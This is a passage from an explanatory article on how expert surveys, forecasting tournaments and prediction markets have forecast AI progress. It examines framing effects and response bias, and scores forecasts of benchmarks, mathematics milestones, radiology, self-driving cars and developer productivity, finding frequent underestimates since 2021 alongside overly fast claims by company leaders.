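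In response, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* seems to rely on the same question, but a prediction of what other panellists will choose is weak support for that headline.

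The discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes another objection, that even the slow scenario contained contested developments. One was a household robot. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a general household robot until mid-2032, although their question set more detailed conditions. An expert who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could only choose "slow".

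### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute had found a much larger effect of wording in 2023, when it asked college graduates about existential risks from AI. One version of the question first listed the odds of some unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), and had people answer in the form "1 in X". This version lowered the estimates by a factor of nearly a million. A reduction of that size would turn a 5% chance of extinction into about 1 in 15 million.

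People who write 5% on a survey may therefore mean something far smaller. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny probabilities.

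The experiment also changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell which mattered. The lightning example may have led people to give answers of a similar size. A lower answer also isn't necessarily a better one. Grace notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. This is only modest evidence, because people who worry about a risk tend to think about it more.

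For timelines, the format probably matters most when the chances are small. At least half of the respondents who gave a chance of FAOL within ten years wrote 0%. Some may have meant 1 in 300 and others 1 in a billion, and these are hard to tell apart when people answer in percentages.

### Who answers?

For the 2023 round, the team tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. It offered $50 and described the topic vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk. About 15% responded, which is fairly typical for such a large survey.

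Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond to the survey as the average person contacted, and women were 66% as likely. Neither difference seems to have changed the HLMI date much, because citation counts had no significant effect on it and only about one in ten of the researchers contacted were women. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

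Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This suggests that campaigners didn't dominate the sample, but also that most respondents were guessing about a subject they hadn't studied closely.

Groups outside the research community can give quite different answers. In the AI Futures Project's open forecasting survey for 2025, the median date for HLMI was 2030, though the survey's definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks. Groups can also differ when they answer the same question. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

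### Is the median what experts believe?

A median can hide wide disagreement. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On FAOL alone, many respondents gave close to 0% for 2100 and many others close to 100%, so a middle figure describes few of them. The respondents may not have realised how divided they were. Of the 671 asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

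Individual researchers may also not have a settled belief for a survey to measure. If Maya would name 2043 on one form and 2063 on another, there is little reason to treat either date as her real opinion. Adamczewski acknowledges that one could describe expert opinion as "undefined or unstable" for this reason.

Averaging many guesses can produce a good estimate if their errors are random. But respondents as a group imply later dates when asked how likely an event is by a fixed year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a fixed probability. At least one of the two question formats must therefore bias the answers, and adding more respondents won't remove that bias.

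The surveys are more reliable for tracking changes, since a bias that stays the same from round to round doesn't hide a shift in opinion. They are good evidence that researchers expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022. Even the FAOL forecast reached 10% by 2037, so the average researcher gave early automation a real chance. But the 50% dates run from about 2040 to 2116 depending on the question, so "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" is too strong. An accurate summary is that the 50% date was 2047 when researchers were asked about every task and 2116 when they were asked about every occupation.

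## Did forecasters underestimate AI capabilities?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI or full automation, but forecasters have made hundreds of predictions about smaller steps, such as when AI would write a good school essay or win gold at a mathematics contest. Many of those dates have passed. Since about 2021, the forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and the largest misses, some by decades, are in mathematics. However, earlier forecasts show little overall bias, and the recent misses reflect far fewer separate surprises than their number suggests.

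### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In the 2016 survey by AI Impacts, researchers predicted when 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible for AI. A task counted as *feasible* once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, and estimated from the researchers' probabilities that they had expected about nine by then.

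He gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. To look for bias, he recalculated the score as if they had all expected slower or faster progress. The score would have worsened to 0.25 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.2 times as long, and to 0.24 if they had expected it sooner by the same factor. With a factor of 1.5, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.29. One would expect this pattern if the forecasts had no bias.

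A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than uninformed guessing. Someone who expected nine milestones to be met but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers did have some idea which milestones would come sooner, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the milestones. He also scored them harshly. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he credited them with only 10% at five and a half years. The grading involved judgement too. According to a note in the version that Rethink Priorities published, he changed his mind about two milestones after readers commented, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

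The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the same list by its median dates. By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, which he called "just right". Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

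Two opposite errors produced this balance. As the AI blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out, AI learned to use language and write programs sooner than the researchers expected, but progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics. Their forecasts were good on average, but would have misled anyone who cared mainly about language or mainly about robots.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage's record from the same period looks similar. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 for a year of predictions about AI. He did best where he could extend a series of numbers, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a feeling that a field was "hot".

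### The same milestones in 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, AI Impacts asked 740 researchers the same questions. Alexander found that nine milestones had happened earlier than their median dates and none later. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because he was writing in June 2023 and the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late.

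The ranges are better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so early. If they had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever happen before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance.

Some of the eight are odd cases, because three of the nine milestones had already been reached before the survey began. For example, a poker program beat leading professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something that had already happened. That can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

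The 2022 results also cast doubt on the good score from 2016. Alexander calculated that the typical milestone's date had moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. To some extent, researchers were repeating the same number of years rather than the same date. If an event happens in 2023, someone who predicted it was "six years" away in both surveys will have been one year too early in 2016 but five years too late in 2022.

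### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and checked where each true value fell within the site's forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, true values should be spread evenly across the distributions, with half above the median and half below.

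Across all the questions together, Prieto found no evidence of bias. The four categories gave different answers.

| Category | Example | Actual values compared with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of text or images | Higher |
| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Lower |
| Publications | Papers in one branch of machine learning | Lower |
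| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly lower, perhaps by chance |

Only the benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, and forecasters underestimated progress on them. Prieto doubted that some of the other questions had much to do with AI progress. The fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. So the overall finding of no bias is a poor guide to forecasts of capabilities. When forecasters overestimated the pace of progress, though, they were often very wrong, as the true value fell below the 10th percentile of their distribution more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

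Other analyses of Metaculus forecasts from this period also found little bias. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Prieto also examined 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no bias. But all of these results come from a period that ended before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

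The exception was a contest on another platform, Hypermind, where forecasters underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran the contest in mid-2021. One benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other, MATH, consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students. Planned Obsolescence, which calls the contestants superforecasters, reported that they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

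Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been lower than theirs, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even less. The forecasts he made in mid-2022 for July 2023 were more accurate. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. They forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds, and the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI benchmarks or contests, and the table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the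 largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025. Since the event happened, its outcome counts as 1 under the Brier rule:

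Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1. If no AI had won gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored an almost perfect 0.0005. One miss like this doesn't show that they were biased.

The percentages for the three benchmarks are presumably the probabilities that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure, not 100%, because half of all results should fall above the median. The experts were only slightly below 50% on QuALITY, while the superforecasters were well below it on all three benchmarks.

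The same forecasters expected climate technology to advance much faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times. General scepticism about new technology therefore doesn't explain why these groups underestimated the speed of AI progress.

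In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect habitual optimism about the technology they study, rather than better knowledge of how it would develop.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though still no better than extending the trend. The institute explained that such rules suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers every subject in the tournament,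 so it isn't evidence that a trend line would have predicted Olympiad gold.

Extending a trend did work well for at least one other capability, forecasting itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalled that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people, and he thought they might be the wrong tool for the job. A year later, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judged that they had come close. By July 2026, AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

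### Forecasts for 2025

By late 2024 many people were asking whether AI progress had stalled. The website AI Digest invited forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
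|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert.) The median respondent was almost exactly right twice, overestimated progress once and underestimated it twice. The biggest miss was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would be reluctant to report a high score because it might suggest their models were dangerous.

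This is the best result for forecasters since ChatGPT, but the respondents had unusual advantages. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%. Anyone who answered after the announcement had already seen much of the year's progress. The respondents were also enthusiasts, whom AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media.

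Forecasters in this group who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy, though those who expected HLMI later did slightly better.

The respondents' forecasts were less accurate on dangerous capabilities. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three areas. The probabilities add up to 1.55 expected increases, about half the actual number, and give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The error was again an underestimate, but three questions are too few to prove a bias.

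### The expert panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported the question about progress scenarios from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), but the panel also answers questions that are easier to score. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

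FrontierMath gives the clearest comparison because several groups forecast results on it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports the latest results alongside the forecasts Todd made as a panel member.

| Forecasters | Asked in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
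| Todd | August 2025 | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel's experts | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | Passed by September 2026 |
| Panel's public sample | 2025 | 50% by 2030 | Passed by September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the forecast AI Digest respondents had made months earlier for the end of 2025. He was still more bullish than most of the panel. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, and AI reached that score in 2026.

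Forecasts about programming proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult coding problems. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

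A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. Going from three problems to five is a smaller improvement than going from 7% to 33% suggests. That is a good reason to be cautious about small benchmarks, but the forecast was still too low. Todd puts the top score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, though he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

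The panel's forecasts of AI's *time horizon* followed the same course. METR defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the institute asked the panel what the longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

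Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, but the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, greatly underestimated progress. He concluded that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he and the panel had put their numbers on record in advance, and a different judge could hardly have scored their FrontierMath forecasts as accurate.

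The panellists have since raised their expectations slightly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute reported in June 2026 that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

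### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and 25 years later mathematicians had solved only one. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a comparable open problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system, along with a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. The system proved that the equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*,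 2026). In November, AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

The first of these solutions came about 28 years before the researchers' median date of 2054. That median allows some chance of success by 2026, but other people's probabilities for the near future were also low.

- Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.
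- Traders on the prediction market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31% in 2025.
- The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, and counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution.
- Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for a solution in a peer-reviewed journal, though only 17 people took part.

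The panel's 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.86 for Todd's 7%. But the panel didn't necessarily foresee what happened. A question about 2040 is much easier to get right than one about 2027, and someone who answered 60% might have expected nothing before 2035. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

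Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities mostly didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster on the panel was asked whether this question was harder than the others. He said it hadn't felt harder, but that the real test was how accurate people turned out to be.

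In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". On 1 September, OpenAI set an AI system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and a week later the company announced a proof for one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. Even the people running the system were surprised. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

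Low forecasts had been right for a long time before that. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance on clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025, and no AI solved one by then. A forecaster who always expected nothing to happen would have had an excellent record on such questions until September 2026.

Older surveys also put advanced mathematics far in the future. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. By 2022 that date had moved to 2037, the largest shift towards an earlier date of any milestone on the list. Strictly, the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorem, and people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem. But AI met the proof requirement 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second. Levermore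 and Alexander couldn't take this into account when they judged the 2016 survey, because in 2023 the milestone still seemed decades away.

These results also avoid a weakness of the evidence from benchmarks. Companies can tune their models to a known set of test problems, so a high score may exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. They couldn't have tuned a model to the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, because nobody knew the answer.

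### Which forecasters came closest?

No group of forecasters has consistently been the most accurate. Domain experts beat superforecasters on all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, but in the 2021 contest the forecasters on Hypermind came closer on the MATH benchmark than the machine learning professor who organised it. Murphy and colleagues found that in 2025 superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, and that the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little. By spring 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected less progress than the experts. They forecast a marginally longer time horizon, and their median date for AGI, on the panel's definition, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050.

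When different groups have been asked the same questions, members of the public have usually predicted the slowest progress. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2024 also did badly. Most of them work on narrow technical problems, and they answered quickly. The AI Digest respondents, who follow AI progress closely out of interest, have the best record on benchmark forecasts.

That ranking may reflect enthusiasm more than skill. When progress outruns almost every forecast, the highest forecast scores best, whatever the reasoning behind it. The climate questions from the 2022 tournament show that the same enthusiasm can produce the worst score.

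The next large test comes in 2030. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

### How many surprises were there?

Forecasters have missed on dozens of questions since 2021, but the misses overlap. They underestimated scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in both the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament, and ChatGPT alone reached five of the milestones that researchers had predicted were years away. Epoch AI notes that models that score higher on one of its five benchmarks tend to score higher on the others, perhaps because the scores reflect one underlying level of capability.

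If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the domain experts, the same two calculations give one in 500 and one in 12. The true figure for each group lies somewhere between its two estimates. The experts' misses could plausibly be bad luck, but that is harder to believe of the superforecasters' misses.

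The misses can reasonably be counted as two large surprises. Language models improved much faster than expected between 2021 and early 2023, which accounts for the misses on MATH, MMLU and the survey milestones. Then, from late 2024, models became much better at long chains of reasoning, which accounts for Olympiad gold, FrontierMath, the coding problems, the longer time horizons and the Millennium problems. The second surprise could be split in two, since solving open problems is different from answering test questions, but it would be hard to justify many more.

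Forecasters could have learned from the first surprise before the second came, which makes a bias more likely, although two surprises in the same direction could still be chance. Planned Obsolescence had described the early misses on MATH and MMLU and warned that many experts would soon be surprised again. The median expert on the LEAP panel still expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a FrontierMath score that it passed within about a year.

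The 2016 survey and the Metaculus tournament found little bias, but they don't contradict this. Most of their forecasts came due before the first surprise was over, and both averaged language or benchmarks with subjects where progress was slower than forecast. The AI Digest survey is a real counterexample. Its respondents were well-informed enthusiasts, some of whom had seen o3's results, and they forecast most benchmarks about right for one year. The evidence for underestimation is therefore strong for language, programming and mathematics since 2021, and weak or absent for robotics, games and AI as a whole before then.

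## Which forecasts about AI were too fast?

Since about 2021, most forecasters have expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. But some prominent people made the opposite mistake, predicting that AI would soon replace radiologists, drive a million taxis or be smarter than any human. Simon and Minsky had made similar mistakes in the 1950s and 1960s. Many of these forecasts were about jobs and products, which suggests that people tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will change anyone's work, though there are large exceptions.

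### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. According to a slightly paraphrased version of his remarks in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he added that it might take ten.

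The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling at the time. Looking back, he separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans without human help from Hinton's advice to stop training people to read them.

The advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reported that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that employers still can't find enough of them. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places that year, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Training takes five or six years, so a student who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would have finished by about 2022.

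Hinton's prediction did better, but it was also too fast. American regulators have cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, and roughly half of US radiologists use AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. But most of these models detect a single condition in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim that AuntMinnie's article rejects. Even if he is right, that took ten years rather than the five Hinton predicted.

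Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. The first was that demand for scans is elastic, so people want many more scans when the price falls. If AI lets a radiologist read scans twice as fast but doctors order twice as many, hospitals still need as many radiologists. American radiologists' case loads did rise by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

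The second reason was that Hinton didn't know what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student who didn't much like people and spent his days interpreting scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise examinations and teach. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes only about a third of their time.

Rules also slow the adoption of AI. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A company that retrains an approved model must get it approved again.

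Hinton now says he was "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thought the general direction was right. He may be right about the direction, but the timing also mattered to students choosing a career.

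### Self-driving cars

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's self-driving project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. If one small service is enough to fulfill Brin's forecast, it was about three years too fast.

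Elon Musk's forecast for Tesla was much worse. In April 2019 he said the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla started carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in June 2025, in Austin, with a small number of cars, each with an employee in the front seat to monitor it.

Early in 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 driverless taxi rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. But this was more than five years after the Phoenix launch, and most Americans live outside those areas. A car that can drive itself in one city still needs testing, permits, depots and maintenance staff in the next. Brin's forecast looks fairly good if it is judged by when the first working service began, but not if it is judged by what most people can use.

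### What company leaders expected

Musk has also made dated forecasts about AI in general. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades such forecasts each year, judged this one mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, though she noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. In 2025 Musk said that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year. If not, he expected it "next year for sure", a phrase he had also used about robotaxis.

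That deadline is the end of 2026, and the forecast has almost certainly failed. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations, but Musk's definition covers everything people do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

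Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Taylor marked this as false for September 2025, at least in any sense that matters, because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after Amodei's later date. The filing doesn't show when the share first passed 90%, and Amodei hadn't limited his forecast to one company. He was too fast by at most a year if the test is Anthropic's own code, and the error was larger if he meant all software.

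Some of his other forecasts aren't due yet. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he has warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years, but he now says AI may also change some kinds of work and create more of them.

Todd's rule of thumb is that, over the 18 months to October 2026, things company leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is his overall impression rather than a tally from a fixed list of forecasts, but Amodei's forecast fits it. The rule doesn't show how to adjust longer forecasts. Something leaders expect in five years could take six if they are always up to a year early, or 15 if they underestimate every wait by a factor of up to three.

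Taylor found that most of the forecasts for 2025 in her collection overestimated AI's progress, but she warns that people who expect a lot of progress soon are the most likely to make notable forecasts, as with published timelines. Her collection is therefore good evidence that bold short-range forecasts usually fail, but we can't infer much from it about forecasters in general.

### A forecast tested by experiment

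METR ran a trial in 2025 that avoids this problem, because the researchers chose the forecasters and asked them all the same question before anyone knew the answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to forecast the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy.

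Everyone expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. The table applies each answer to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

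The fourth row is the most surprising. After months of using the tools, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

Becker and colleagues found several likely causes of the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had knowledge of them that the AI lacked. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI could have saved time on a small new project or an unfamiliar one, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general. But Becker and colleagues had described the projects and developers to the outside experts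 in detail, so unfamiliarity with the setting doesn't excuse the experts' forecasts.

The result soon went out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time the original developers took by 18% and the time the new developers took by 4%. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges from a sizeable reduction to a 9% increase.

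They are probably also too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

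The original developers had forecast a saving of 24% in early 2025, and METR measured 18% for some of them within about a year. If the 18% figure is about right, their forecast was too fast by a year or less but not wrong about what AI tools would do.

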